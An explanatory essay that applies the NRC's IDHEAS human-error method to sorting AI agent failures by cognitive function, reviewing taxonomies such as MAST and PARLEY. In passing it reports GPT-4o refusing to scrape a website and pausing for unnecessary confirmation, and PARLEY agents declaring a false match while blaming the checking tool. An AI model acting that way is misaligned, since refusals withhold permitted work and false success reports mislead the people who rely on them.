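# Grouping AI failure evidence by cognitive function instead of by benchmark

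## The question and its precedent in nuclear human reliability analysis

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write code or summarise a document. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading their results. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. A transcript is the step-by-step record of one run. Developers and outside evaluators mostly measure agents with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt, and file the results by benchmark.

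Suppose an agent fails 30 of 100 tasks on a benchmark of office work that involves looking up figures in documents, filling in forms and sending the results to someone. An employer is considering it for a job it hasn't been tested on, matching suppliers' invoices against delivery notes. The 70% score doesn't help much, because it would be the same whatever caused the failures. The agent may have misread a figure in all 30 failed tasks, which would make it a bad choice for matching invoices. Or it may have read every figure correctly and failed because of one badly built web form, which the invoice job doesn't involve.

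An evaluator could instead sort the 30 failures by the kind of cognitive work that went wrong and do the same for other benchmarks. The evaluator could then estimate the agent's performance on the untested job from its record at each kind of work the job requires. This would be useful because there are endless jobs but perhaps only a few kinds of cognitive work. Whether AI failure evidence can support such estimates is an open question, but engineers who estimate human error in nuclear power plants have worked on the same problem for years.

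### Five functions and their context

Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk assessment that estimates how likely people are to fail at safety-critical actions. These estimates go into a nuclear plant's overall risk model, alongside the failure probabilities of its pumps and valves. Operators almost never perform many of the most important actions, so there is little data from which to estimate failure rates. In *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, Xing and Chang (2018) counted about fifty methods for producing these estimates and noted that the results varied with both the method and the analyst.

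Their employer, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), developed the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) partly in response. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) set out the general version in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*. The NRC published a working version for risk analysts in October 2022, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*.

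An IDHEAS analysis starts from an event, such as a reactor losing its normal cooling. The analyst identifies the important human actions in that event, such as starting an emergency form of cooling, and splits each into critical tasks, meaning those whose failure would make the whole action fail. The analyst then determines which of five functions each critical task needs. Each function has failure modes, which are specific, observable ways of failing at it. Context factors, called performance-influencing factors in IDHEAS, raise or lower the failure rate. Examples include a confusing display, an unfamiliar scenario, and a second job to do at the same time.

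| Function | What it covers | A failure mode in IDHEAS | A possible equivalent in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing cues, gathering information | Misreading an indicator | Reads 1,450 as 1,540 in a tool's output |
| Understanding | Fitting the information into a picture of the situation | Ending the search for data too early | Blames the network after reading only the first error message |
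| Decisionmaking | Choosing strategies, making plans | Planning a response that cannot work | Plans to edit a file that it has no permission to change |
| Action execution | Carrying out the plan | Skipping a step of a procedure | Sends a form without the required attachment |
| Coordination | Separate teams working together | Losing common ground | Two agents work from different versions of a specification |

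The agent examples are illustrations and not part of IDHEAS. In the last row, NRC staff use "coordination" only for interactions between teams. They classify a misunderstanding within one control-room crew under whichever of the other four functions the crew was performing at the time. Anyone who applies the scheme to a system of several agents has to decide whether the agents form one crew or several, because the same garbled message would be classified differently in each case.

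The general version of IDHEAS has three levels of detail: the five functions, a handful of steps within each, and the observable failure modes. IDHEAS-ECA keeps only the top level, so "failure of detection" is itself the failure mode, partly because working through the full list takes analysts so long. Even with only five categories, NRC staff acknowledge that the boundaries between detection and understanding, and between understanding and decisionmaking, can be ambiguous. An operator who checks several indicators to gather information is performing detection. An operator who has read them all correctly, still cannot explain what is going on, and looks for more readings is performing understanding. Both would look much the same on a control room camera, and a transcript of an AI agent running a second search is ambiguous in the same way.

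### From functions to a number

Xing and Chang give a simplified formula for the probability of one failure mode:

Pc = P0 × (w1 + w2 + w3 + …) × R

Pc is the probability that the failure mode occurs. P0 is its base rate, the probability when all the relevant context factors are in their normal state. Each w is the weight of one context factor in a poor state, or how much that state adds to the error rate compared with the normal one. R accounts for interactions between context factors and equals 1 if there are none. Xing and Chang offer this formula as the simplest linear form and say that cognitive research has not established the true relation.

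Taken literally, it cannot be quite right. If a weight is the ratio of the error rate in the poor state to the rate in the normal state, then four context factors in their normal state have a weight of 1 each, and together they quadruple the base rate although nothing is wrong. If a weight is only the added part, four normal factors have weights of 0 and people never err. IDHEAS-ECA uses a different form, which removes the problem:

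P = P0 × [1 + (w1 − 1) + (w2 − 1) + …] ÷ Re

Each w is now explicitly the error rate with the context factor in a poor state divided by the rate when the factor has no effect, so a harmless factor adds nothing. The interaction term R is gone. Re is a recovery factor, 1 by default and larger where people have a real chance to notice and correct a mistake. Three of the 20 context factors now set P0 (scenario familiarity, the availability and reliability of information, and task complexity), and the other 17 supply the weights.

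A driving experiment that Xing and Chang cite gives a rough idea of how much the repair improves predictions. Experienced drivers on a simple task had an error rate of 12%. Inexperience alone raised it to 21% and complexity alone to 25%, so the two weights are 1.75 and 2.08. For inexperienced drivers on a complex task, adding the increments, as in the later formula, predicts 34%. Adding the raw ratios, as in the earlier formula, predicts 46%, and multiplying them predicts 44%. The observed rate was 32%. This result supports adding increments, but it is somewhat awkward for IDHEAS-ECA itself, which puts complexity into the base rate and then multiplies the base rate by the rest, and so would predict 44% with these ratios. NRC staff list interactions between context factors among the things they still have to model.

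One more step takes the analyst from functions to a task. A critical task that needs several functions fails if any one of them fails. With invented probabilities of 1% for detection, 3% for understanding and 2% for action execution, the task fails with probability 1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98), or about 5.9%. This is the step that would let an evaluator estimate a job nobody has tested, since the three inputs could come from three other jobs. (IDHEAS-ECA also adds, by the same arithmetic, the probability that people run out of time. For an agent that might be the limit on steps in its harness.)

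The sum only works if each failure is judged on the assumption that the earlier functions succeeded. In IDHEAS-ECA, a failure of understanding presupposes that people had the right cues and still misjudged the situation, and a failure of decisionmaking presupposes that they understood it. So an agent that misreads a figure and then reasons correctly from the wrong figure has failed only at detection. An evaluator who also marks down its understanding because the final diagnosis was wrong counts one failure twice and overestimates the risk of every task that needs both functions.

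### Where the numbers come from

The formula requires base rates and weights, and no single source has them all. Xing and Chang's 2018 slides, *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data*, describe an ideal in which the same people repeat the same task thousands of times in an identical context, then do the same for every other context. The actual literature is scattered across aviation, medicine, driving, maintenance and laboratory psychology. Xing and Chang's conference paper sorts the usable data into three kinds.

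Some sources count errors against known opportunities, which gives a failure rate. In German nuclear plants, for example, maintenance workers made an error once in 490 occasions of operating a circuit breaker under normal conditions, once in 33 when connecting a cable between a test facility and a control cabinet, and once in 7 when transporting fuel assemblies. These rates can inform P0 for action execution. However, the conference paper gives 1 in 36 for "reassembly of component elements", while the slides from the same summer give 1 in 888 for the same label. The two numbers may well describe different conditions, and pooling them by label alone would mix rates that differ by a factor of about 25.

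Other sources record how the error rate changes with context. Pilots have to read back the instructions that air traffic controllers give them by radio, and they make more errors when a transmission contains more separate messages. Xing and Chang report error rates of about 4% at a complexity of 4 messages, 30% at 12 and more than 50% above 20. The 30% figure looks doubtful. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra of the database behind IDHEAS-ECA, repeats it in the text, but the table gives 11% at 11 messages, 23% at 15 and 32% only at 17. The error rate rises steeply in both versions. However, a user would apply the ratio between two points on the curve to another task, and that ratio depends a good deal on which version is right.

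The same entry shows how much judgement the classification takes. Xing and colleagues filed the readback errors under understanding, reasoning that pilots must comprehend the messages and relate them to one another. Filing them under detection would also be defensible, because the task involves listening to a message and repeating it, and IDHEAS has a detection failure mode for information that people perceive but fail to retain. The choice determines which function's base rate the pilots' errors will inform.

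Data like these also show why IDHEAS keeps separate weights for each function. In an experiment described on the slides, pilots watched for signs of icing, either as their only task or while also handling air traffic control. The second task raised detection errors (missed cues) from 2.8% to 21%, a factor of about 7, and errors of understanding (wrong diagnoses) from 1% to 37%, a factor of 37. A single weight for distraction would have been badly wrong for at least one of these functions.

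The remaining sources report only what share of recorded errors each cause accounted for. A study of aircraft maintenance attributed 16% of errors to communication, 12% to equipment and tools, and 12% to the work environment. A study of British railway accidents put safety culture at 19% and familiarity at 15%. Nobody recorded how many maintenance jobs or train journeys went without an error, so these data can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Xing and Chang use them only to decide which context factors deserve attention for a given kind of error.

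Each kind has a counterpart in AI evaluation. A scored benchmark run counts errors against known opportunities, but each opportunity is a whole task. Operating a circuit breaker is close to pure action execution, so its error rate of 1 in 490 applies almost directly to that function. An agent on a benchmark reads, diagnoses, plans and types within one task, and the score does not separate these. Controlled comparisons correspond to the pilot data. The evaluator changes one condition, such as document length or harness design, holds the rest fixed and obtains a weight. Failure taxonomies, which researchers build by reading the transcripts of failed runs and sorting the failures by type, correspond to the list of causes in aircraft maintenance. Like that list, they cannot give error rates unless somebody also counts the opportunities.

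AI evaluators can repeat trials much more easily than the NRC can. They can restart an agent a thousand times from the same state, limited mostly by the cost of computing, whereas nobody can make a reactor crew lose its cooling a thousand times in identical conditions. But the agents they study are less stable than people. Maintenance workers ten years from now will misconnect cables for much the same reasons as today's, while an agent's failure rate may change with the next model release or a different harness.

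### How much of the nuclear result was pooling

The NRC used expert judgement as well as human error data to set the values in the formula. Xing and Chang describe how NRC staff brought the data into a common structure and then used them to inform expert judgement about actions outside the control room. For the base rates and weights in IDHEAS-ECA, NRC staff report that they had too little data and had to rely on interpolation, reasoning and engineering judgement. They anchored values on data from plant operations where they had any, and relied least on laboratory experiments with students. Where a source mixed several functions or context factors and there were few others to compare it with, they estimated a range and took the middle. For some aspects of work processes and teamwork, they had no usable error rates and assigned a provisional weight of 1.1 or 1.2. They recommend formal Bayesian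 updating, in which new counts revise an earlier estimate by a fixed rule, as future work.

Testing has also been limited. In 2019 six analysts used the IDHEAS-ECA software on a set of emergency actions. The NRC says this exercise neither verified nor validated the method, because the analysts skipped the qualitative steps that come first. In the draft database, Xing and colleagues warned that nobody had independently verified its data points and advised practitioners to check them before use. The NRC released the database as a research letter, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January of that year. A few months earlier, Chang (2024) had called the qualitative tools mature and described estimating error probabilities as the part still in development.

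Xing and Chang, however, found in a meta-analysis of part of their collection that error rates generally converged across studies, and that results from simple laboratory tasks agreed with results from complex simulations. If that holds up, it is the strongest reason to think that an error rate from one task can apply to another. In their example, doing two tasks at once mostly made the error rate one to two times higher than doing one. The 37-fold rise in wrong diagnoses in the icing experiment is far outside that range, so the convergence has at least one exception.

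The precedent therefore supports grouping evidence by cognitive function more strongly than it supports the numbers. NRC staff think IDHEAS-ECA could be used outside the nuclear field, but they built its functions from research on human cognition. KRAIL involves language models, but it uses them to estimate human error, not to study their own failures. Of the 20 context factors in IDHEAS-ECA, unreliable information, poor instructions and interruptions plainly apply to a single AI agent, while mental fatigue and staffing have no obvious meaning for one.

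### Failure rate and failure share

Published AI results come in the same two forms as the German maintenance figures and the aircraft maintenance percentages. Both forms look like percentages, so an example with agents can help show the difference.

Agent A fails 100 of 1,000 runs, and 30 of those failures come from planning. Agent B fails 20 of 1,000 runs, 12 of them from planning. For now, we assume that each run requires the agent to plan exactly once. The failure share of planning is the number of planning failures divided by all recorded failures, which is 30% for A and 60% for B. The failure rate is the number of planning failures divided by the number of opportunities to plan, which is 3% for A and 1.2% for B. B fails at planning less than half as often as A, but a reader who sees only the shares will conclude that B is the worse planner.

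A function's share of failures can also change when the function itself has not. If A's developers cut its other 70 failures to 10 without changing planning, planning's share rises from 30% to 75%, but its failure rate is still 3%. A rising share of planning failures across generations of agents is therefore consistent with planning getting worse, and also with everything except planning improving.

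A share can still be converted to a rate if the right totals are reported with it. The rate is the share multiplied by the number of failures and divided by the number of opportunities. For A, 0.30 × 100 ÷ 1,000 gives 3% again. An author who publishes a taxonomy of agent failures can make it reusable with very little extra work by stating how many runs there were and how many failed, as long as the taxonomy is based on all the failures or a random sample of them. The shares in the aircraft maintenance study cannot be converted to rates because the number of jobs is missing.

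The assumption of one planning occasion per run is the weak point, and dropping it can reverse the comparison. Suppose A's runs are long, with 20 planning decisions each, and B's are short, with 2. A then has 30 failures in 20,000 decisions, or 0.15%, and B has 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%, so B's rate per decision is four times as high. The rate per run is the right one for rerunning the same tasks, but predicting failures on a new task with, say, 8 planning decisions requires the rate per decision. Calculating that rate requires a defensible way of counting decisions in a transcript, which is much harder than counting runs.

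Recovery complicates the numerator in a similar way. Suppose A made 50 planning errors in its 1,000 runs and caught 20 of them in time to finish the task. An evaluator who reads only the failed transcripts finds 30 and reports 3%. With one decision per run, the underlying error rate is 5%, and the recovery factor Re in the IDHEAS-ECA formula is 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7. The 3% figure is fine for tasks that give the agent the same chances to notice its mistakes. On a task without such feedback, such as one where a payment leaves the account as soon as the agent sends it, 5% is the better guess. NRC staff also warn that an analyst who divides their base rates by a recovery factor may count the same correction twice, because the people behind those rates were already checking their own work or each other's.

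## Failure taxonomies made by reading agent transcripts

Researchers usually publish a failure taxonomy as a list of defined types, with the share of failures in each. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems in which several agents work together, groups existing taxonomies by whether they sort failures by system structure, stage of the run, or the chain from cause to effect. None of these is cognitive function, so anyone who wants failure data by function has to re-sort it.

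### How a taxonomy is made

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) shows the usual procedure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five multi-agent systems that were writing programs or solving maths problems. Six experts read them without a preset list of categories. They briefly labelled each problem they saw, compared labels across transcripts, merged labels for the same problem, and stopped when new transcripts revealed no new types. Each expert spent over 20 hours on this work, and together they identified 14 failure modes.

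The next step is to find out whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. Three experts separately labelled five transcripts, discussed their disagreements, changed the definitions, and repeated this for three rounds. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two coders would match if each assigned labels at random at their usual frequency. κ is 0 for coders who do no better than that and 1 for coders who always agree. Cemri and colleagues reached 0.88 in the final rounds, but the three rounds covered only 15 transcripts, and the experts had spent about ten hours discussing their disagreements. A later round on two systems and two benchmarks not used to build the taxonomy gave 0.79, which is still high.

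OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 transcripts. Against expert labels it was 94% accurate, with a κ of 0.77. Accuracy is higher than κ because most failure modes are absent from most transcripts, so two coders who each mark few modes will often agree by chance (about 74% of the time, judging from the two figures). The model missed 23% of the experts' labels, and 17% of the labels it assigned were wrong by the experts' standard. These errors nearly cancel in the total count, leaving it about 8% too low, but they may not cancel within a single failure mode. Cemri and colleagues also warn that an automated annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms, which would harm data grouped by function more than an error in the total would.

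### Four taxonomies and their samples

The most common failure mode in MAST is repeating a finished step (15.7%), followed by a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action (13.2%), not recognising that the task is over (12.4%), and disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%). Cemri and colleagues present these figures as the prevalence of each mode in the 1,642 transcripts, but they must be shares of all the labels rather than shares of runs, because one run can show several modes and the 14 percentages sum to 100%. Of the three broad categories, system design accounts for 44%, misalignment between agents for 32% and verification for 24%.

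These shares depend on which systems are in the sample. Nearly 600 of the transcripts come from one framework, AG2, working on maths and exam questions, while three other systems contribute 30 each. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 42%, 37% and 21% for the same three categories, apparently from an earlier sample of just over 200 transcripts.

A system's design also affects how it fails, even when the model stays the same. MetaGPT and ChatDev both simulate a software company. With GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures of system design and inter-agent alignment than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. In ChatDev, giving the agent that plays the chief executive the final say improved task success by 9.4%. A failure rate taken from MAST would therefore describe a model and its harness together.

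Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, worked on a smaller scale but reported complete totals. They ran 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling on three agent frameworks with two models, for 204 runs in total, and studied the logs of the 104 that failed. They sorted the failures into 19 causes under three phases (planning, execution and response generation) and settled disagreements by discussion instead of measuring agreement. They name the most common cause in each phase but do not say in the text how many failures it explains, which is the only number missing for calculating its failure rate per run.

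One of their results suggests that these causes do not always reflect a lack of ability. GPT-4o mini completed 54 of its 102 runs, while the larger GPT-4o completed only 46. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to make a valid plan and then stop, either to ask for unnecessary confirmation or because it refused to scrape a website. An evaluator who labels such runs as planning failures will underestimate the larger model's planning ability.

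Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied newer models (variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4) on tasks that they made longer in stages. The tasks came from web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. Their seven categories are:

- environment, such as missing a change in the surroundings
- instruction, such as understanding only part of the request
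- false assumption
- planning error
- catastrophic forgetting, where the agent ignores a constraint that is still in its context
- memory limitation, where the information has dropped out of the context
- history error accumulation, where an early mistake grows

Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed transcripts agreed with a κ of 0.61. A language model judge agreed with one expert at 0.84, also on 40 transcripts, which is oddly higher than the agreement between the two experts. The judge may have picked up that expert's reading of the categories. If so, 0.84 measures consistency with one expert and is weaker evidence that the labels are right.

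Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5% of failures to the course of the run (environment, instruction, planning and accumulated errors) and 27.5% to the design of the agent (memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions). These shares can't be converted to rates from the totals they give. They describe their 3,100-odd transcripts once as all the runs they collected and once as the failed ones, although many runs on the shorter tasks succeeded. They also say that one run can belong to several categories, yet the two groups sum to exactly 100%.

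They report that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Some of this would happen even if the agent performed every step equally well. With a constant error rate of 1% per step, an agent would complete 90% of 10-step tasks without an error, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. A longer task also gives an agent more chances to forget an early instruction. With a constant error rate, though, success would fall fastest at the start, but Wang and colleagues found that it held fairly steady before falling sharply. This suggests that some function does get worse as tasks get longer, although they measured length in subtasks, which varied in their number of steps.

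The categories in *AgentDebug* come closest to cognitive functions. Its AgentErrorTaxonomy sorts failures by the part of the agent where they arise: memory, reflection, planning, action, or system-level operations. The accompanying AgentErrorBench contains annotated failed transcripts from ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), GAIA (questions that require search and tools), and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The AgentDebug method looks for the root-cause error in a failed run and gives the agent feedback about it.

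On AgentErrorBench, the method got the whole diagnosis right 24% more often than the strongest alternative, and the step right 17% more often. Its feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%, for example. The diagnoses were evidently useful, but an agent might also improve with a vaguer hint and another attempt, so the gain doesn't establish that the method identified the right function.

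### Fitting the categories to the five functions

The table below places these categories under the five functions of IDHEAS. It also includes the taxonomy from *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026), which studied pairs of agents solving puzzles. None of these researchers used the IDHEAS functions, so the placements are judgements based on their definitions, and another analyst would place some categories differently.

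| Source | Detection | Understanding | Decisionmaking | Action execution | Coordination | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDebug* | Memory | None | Planning | Action | None | Reflection; system |
| Cemri and colleagues | Loss of conversation history | Not recognising that the task is over; failing to ask for clarification | Task derailment; premature termination | Reasoning-action mismatch | Withholding information; ignoring another agent's input | Disobeying the task or role; step repetition; conversation reset; missing or incorrect verification |
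| Lu and colleagues | Losing part of the conversation | None | Improper or unrealistic plans | Flawed code; unused tools; wrong output format | None | Failed self-refinement; missing files or packages; running out of rounds |
| Wang and colleagues | Missed change in the environment; catastrophic forgetting | Misunderstood instruction; false assumption | Planning error | None | None | Memory limitation; accumulated errors; disturbed environment; ill-defined instruction |
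| Hernandez and Wilson | Visual interpretation | Spatial reasoning | None | None | Grounding | Progress tracking; feedback integration; verification |

With these placements, 48.5% of the labels in MAST and 71% of the errors in PARLEY do not belong to a single function. An empty cell does not mean that a function never failed. Wang and colleagues, for example, have no category for execution, so they have to put a slip in carrying out a sound plan in another category.

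Memory failures are the easiest of the awkward cases to classify. IDHEAS has no memory function and puts lost information under detection, along with information that people never noticed. This suits catastrophic forgetting quite well, because a language model processes its whole context again for each output. Ignoring an instruction that is still in the context is therefore more like overlooking a line on a page than like a human lapse of memory. In memory limitation, however, the harness has already removed the information, so the agent has nothing to detect. IDHEAS-ECA would treat this as a context factor, poor availability of information, which raises the failure rate of whichever function needs the missing information.

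Reflection and verification cannot go under one function because each uses several. An agent checking its work can fail at reading the result, judging what it means or deciding whether to change course. A checking failure makes a run fail only when there was an earlier mistake to catch. In the IDHEAS-ECA formula, it would lower the recovery factor Re. An evaluator who classifies it as a new failure of understanding would count the original mistake and the missed chance to correct it as two equal failures.

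Several of the remaining categories are symptoms. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups getting stuck in a loop, stopping too early and failing to stop under control flow. An agent may repeat a step because it missed the output of the first attempt, misunderstood it, or has no better plan. Lu and colleagues describe an agent that looked up a column in a data table and got an error because the real column name contained an extra space. It then tried to fetch a whole row, got nothing, and kept failing until it ran out of rounds. They file this under response generation, the phase in which the run ended, but the useful fact for another task is that the agent didn't notice the space or couldn't interpret the error.

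Other leftover failures have causes outside the agent. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that the same symptom can come from an agent choosing the wrong action, a broken tool, or a combination of the two, and records the source of a failure separately from its stage and the capability involved. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules to identify many of the technical faults, such as a document in a format that the tools cannot open, and leaves reasoning errors to a language model judge. Both approaches would avoid counting a broken website as a planning failure by the agent.

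The share of failures assigned to coordination depends on how the analyst defines it. MAST attributes 32% of its labels to misalignment between agents, but 13.2 points of that are mismatches between what an agent reasoned and what it did, which an agent can produce alone, and another 7.4 are drifting off the task. Only withholding information (0.85%) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) strictly require two agents. The share for coordination can therefore be anywhere from under 3% to 32%, or zero if the analyst treats the agents as one crew, as NRC staff would treat the people in a control room.

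Mapping one AI taxonomy onto another is not much easier. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and hold private information, and maps its failure modes onto MAST. Two of its five modes for finding and delegating to other agents have no counterpart in MAST. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that settled on a midpoint when trying to reach a consensus, and finds no single MAST mode that fits this case.

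### PARLEY's pairs of agents

Hernandez and Wilson, both at Microsoft Research, built PARLEY to study how two agents work together when each has only part of what the task requires. They used four puzzles and ran each 100 times:

- **Abstract figures.** One agent sees a sequence of figures and describes it to a partner, who has to reproduce it. The pairs succeeded in 34% of conversations.
- **Grid.** Both agents see a three-by-three grid and must match a target pattern, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles. They succeeded in 73%.
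- **Scene.** Each agent sees a version of the same scene with different objects missing, and the pair has to find the differences. They succeeded in 80%.
- **Map.** One agent sees a map with obstacles and directs a partner who can move but cannot see it. They succeeded in 55%.

Overall the pairs solved 60.5% of the 400 puzzles. A conversation ended when they succeeded or reached 30 turns.

GPT-4o played both agents in every conversation and also acted as the judge, listing the errors in each conversation whether or not the pair had succeeded. It listed 1,621 errors, about four per conversation. The judge described each error in general terms without mentioning the puzzle, and a second model turned the descriptions into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the descriptions are similar. Hernandez and Wilson used an algorithm to group the vectors into three categories and then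 split each category in two. They chose the number of categories and subcategories themselves, so the taxonomy's tidy structure is partly a result of that choice.

| Category | Pattern | Share of errors | Puzzle with the most cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (11.6%) | Visual interpretation | 5.6% | Grid (96.7% of cases) |
| Perception | Spatial reasoning | 6.0% | Map (81.6%) |
| Adaptation (36.3%) | Progress tracking | 15.1% | Map (49.2%) |
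| Adaptation | Feedback integration | 21.2% | Abstract figures (63.7%) |
| Coordination (52.1%) | Verification | 34.7% | Grid (33.4%) |
| Coordination | Grounding, or establishing what the other means | 17.4% | Scene (42.6%) |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and developers had much stronger models by the time PARLEY appeared. Hernandez and Wilson accept that their frequencies describe GPT-4o on these puzzles. GPT-4o was also the judge, and it may miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes as a player. Because one model did all the coding, there is no agreement between coders to report.

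### Do the patterns carry over between tasks?

Hernandez and Wilson conclude that the patterns generalise across tasks. This matters for pooling because a pattern that carries over from a grid to a map might also carry over to an office job. Their evidence is a statistical model that predicts whether a conversation succeeds from the patterns in it, with a separate baseline for each puzzle. The intraclass correlation was 0.17, meaning that 17% of the variation in outcome remaining after accounting for the patterns was between puzzles and the rest was within them.

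But this number measures how much success differs between puzzles, not whether the same errors occur in each, and the table suggests that they often do not. Only three of about 91 visual errors came from outside the grid puzzle, although agents also had to read pictures in the other puzzles. This may be because a misread symbol on a grid is easy to spot, while a misread abstract figure looks like a poor description and is classified as a grounding error. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate of visual error for any other task.

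The model also assumes that each pattern has the same effect in all four puzzles, so it cannot test whether ignoring feedback does as much damage on the map as on the grid. A model that let the effect vary by puzzle could test this, though four puzzles would provide little data for it.

The variation between puzzles is not very small either. Its estimated variance in the model is 0.028, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points in the baseline, compared with about 21 points for the raw success rates of the four puzzles. Which of the six patterns occurred therefore explains only a modest part of why some puzzles were harder, and an evaluator who used these patterns to predict success on a fifth puzzle would still be unsure of its baseline by about 17 points.

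The claim is better supported for verification errors. They occurred in all four puzzles, and no single puzzle had more than about a third of them.

### Errors in successful runs

Verification errors, the most common pattern in PARLEY, appeared in 89.3% of successful conversations and 70.3% of unsuccessful ones. Pairs failed in about 34% of the conversations that contained a verification error and about 64% of those that didn't. A developer who looked only at how often each pattern appeared would fix verification errors first.

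Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs were more active, so they checked more often and had more chances to check badly, but could recover from the mistake. The mix of puzzles probably also contributes, since 61% of verification errors came from the grid and scene puzzles, which had the highest success rates. When the statistical model controls for the puzzle and the other patterns, verification errors do predict failure, though less strongly than ignored feedback. They therefore seem to be harmful, but a run can still succeed after one.

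Ignored feedback appeared in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones, the largest ratio of any pattern. But unsuccessful conversations ran for the full 30 turns, while successful ones averaged 11.1, so the unsuccessful pairs had far more chances to ignore feedback. If the chance of doing so were the same on every turn, the extra turns alone would raise 21.5% to about 48%. This rough calculation suggests that close to half of the gap comes from the longer conversations.

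Hernandez and Wilson also tested whether the taxonomy could help agents by adding six instructions to their prompts, one for each pattern, and running 200 more conversations. Success rose from 60.5% to 70.5% (p = 0.019). It rose by 7 to 13 points in each of the four puzzles, though no single puzzle's increase was statistically significant. The pairs received all six instructions at once, and the study did not compare these with general advice to be careful. The result therefore supports using the instructions together, but does not show whether any one category identified a real cause.

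### One event with four possible codes

In one conversation on the grid puzzle, the checking tool reports one remaining difference, but both agents declare that the grids "perfectly match" and blame "an error in the verification system". Hernandez and Wilson classify this as a verification error, under coordination. At least four codes are defensible, depending on what happened before the agents declared a match.

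If the agents misread the picture, that is a detection failure. Suppose a cell contains a cross and both agents see a circle. Their conclusion follows sensibly from what they saw. Under the IDHEAS rule, later functions start from what the earlier ones delivered, so only detection has failed.

If the agents read every cell correctly and could have seen the difference, the failure is one of understanding. The tool's report matched the picture, but the agents explained the report away.

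Action execution is the right code if the agents had a sound procedure but skipped part of it. They may have intended to look at the grid again after every report from the tool, then declared success without looking. An evaluator would need to find that intention in the transcript, because if the agents never meant to look again, the fault is in the plan.

To count as a coordination failure, the fault has to lie in how the agents interact. One agent may have noticed the difference but given way when the other announced a match, or each may have relied on the other to check. Hernandez and Wilson describe agents in their transcripts that abandon correct positions when a partner disagrees.

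An evaluator can settle some of this from the transcript, because PARLEY stores the screenshots and tool calls for every turn. The evaluator can compare the picture with the agents' descriptions and see whether anyone looked again. It is harder to tell a misreading from a careless statement, since both leave the same false sentence in the record. Another example from the same puzzle shows how close the categories are. Hernandez and Wilson classify it as a perception failure because an agent misreads the target pattern, but differences also remain after the pair makes several corrections.

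The choice affects the totals. Verification errors make up 34.7% of all errors in PARLEY. If a third of them began with a misread picture, moving those errors to perception would double its share from 11.6% to about 23% and reduce coordination from 52% to about 41%. Someone using these numbers to choose an agent for reading invoices would then judge GPT-4o quite differently.

### Missing opportunities

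Analysing more transcripts would make these shares more precise but would not turn them into rates. This applies even to *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues), which analysed around 10,000 transcripts from seven models on four benchmarks to find out which abilities agents lack. Some reporting methods also discard information the researchers had. *UniACE* (2026) allows several labels for each failed run and then scales the results to a distribution, so an agent with 20 errors and one with 200 can have identical profiles.

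*Aegis* (2025) comes closer to counting opportunities for failure. It covers 142 failed runs with 3,656 turns between agent and environment, and records the first subtask that failed in each run. That is about one failure every 26 turns. Leaving out turns from successful runs makes this rate too high, while including turns after the first failure makes it too low. *Aegis* also omits mistakes that the agent corrected, so its data could help estimate a rate of uncorrected failures, but not a base rate or a recovery factor.

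PARLEY is more useful in this respect because it includes the successful conversations. Its 1,621 errors came from 400 conversations, and verification errors occurred about 1.4 times per conversation. Calculating a rate per check would require the number of times the agents checked their work, which Hernandez and Wilson don't report. They could count the checks in the grid puzzle without reading the transcripts, because each check is a tool call and the logs record every call. No comparable record exists for understanding or decision-making, because agents don't call a tool each time they interpret something.

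A taxonomy made by reading transcripts is also limited to the failures that the agents' tasks provoke. If the tasks are maths problems and small programs, and none requires an agent to notice a one-digit difference between two documents, the taxonomy will have no entry for missing such a difference, even if the agent would often do so when matching invoices. *ProbeAgent* (2026) notes that diagnosing failed runs afterwards leaves open how to construct new tasks that would reveal further failures.

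## Tests of whether the failed function can be identified

An evaluator can classify a failed run by function only after finding the error that caused the failure, which is hard because one error often leads to others. Suppose an agent misreads a web page and concludes that a customer has cancelled an order. It plans a refund, which would be the right response to a cancellation, and issues it correctly. The transcript ends with a wrong payment, which looks like a failure of action execution, but under IDHEAS, only the misreading would count, as a failure of detection.

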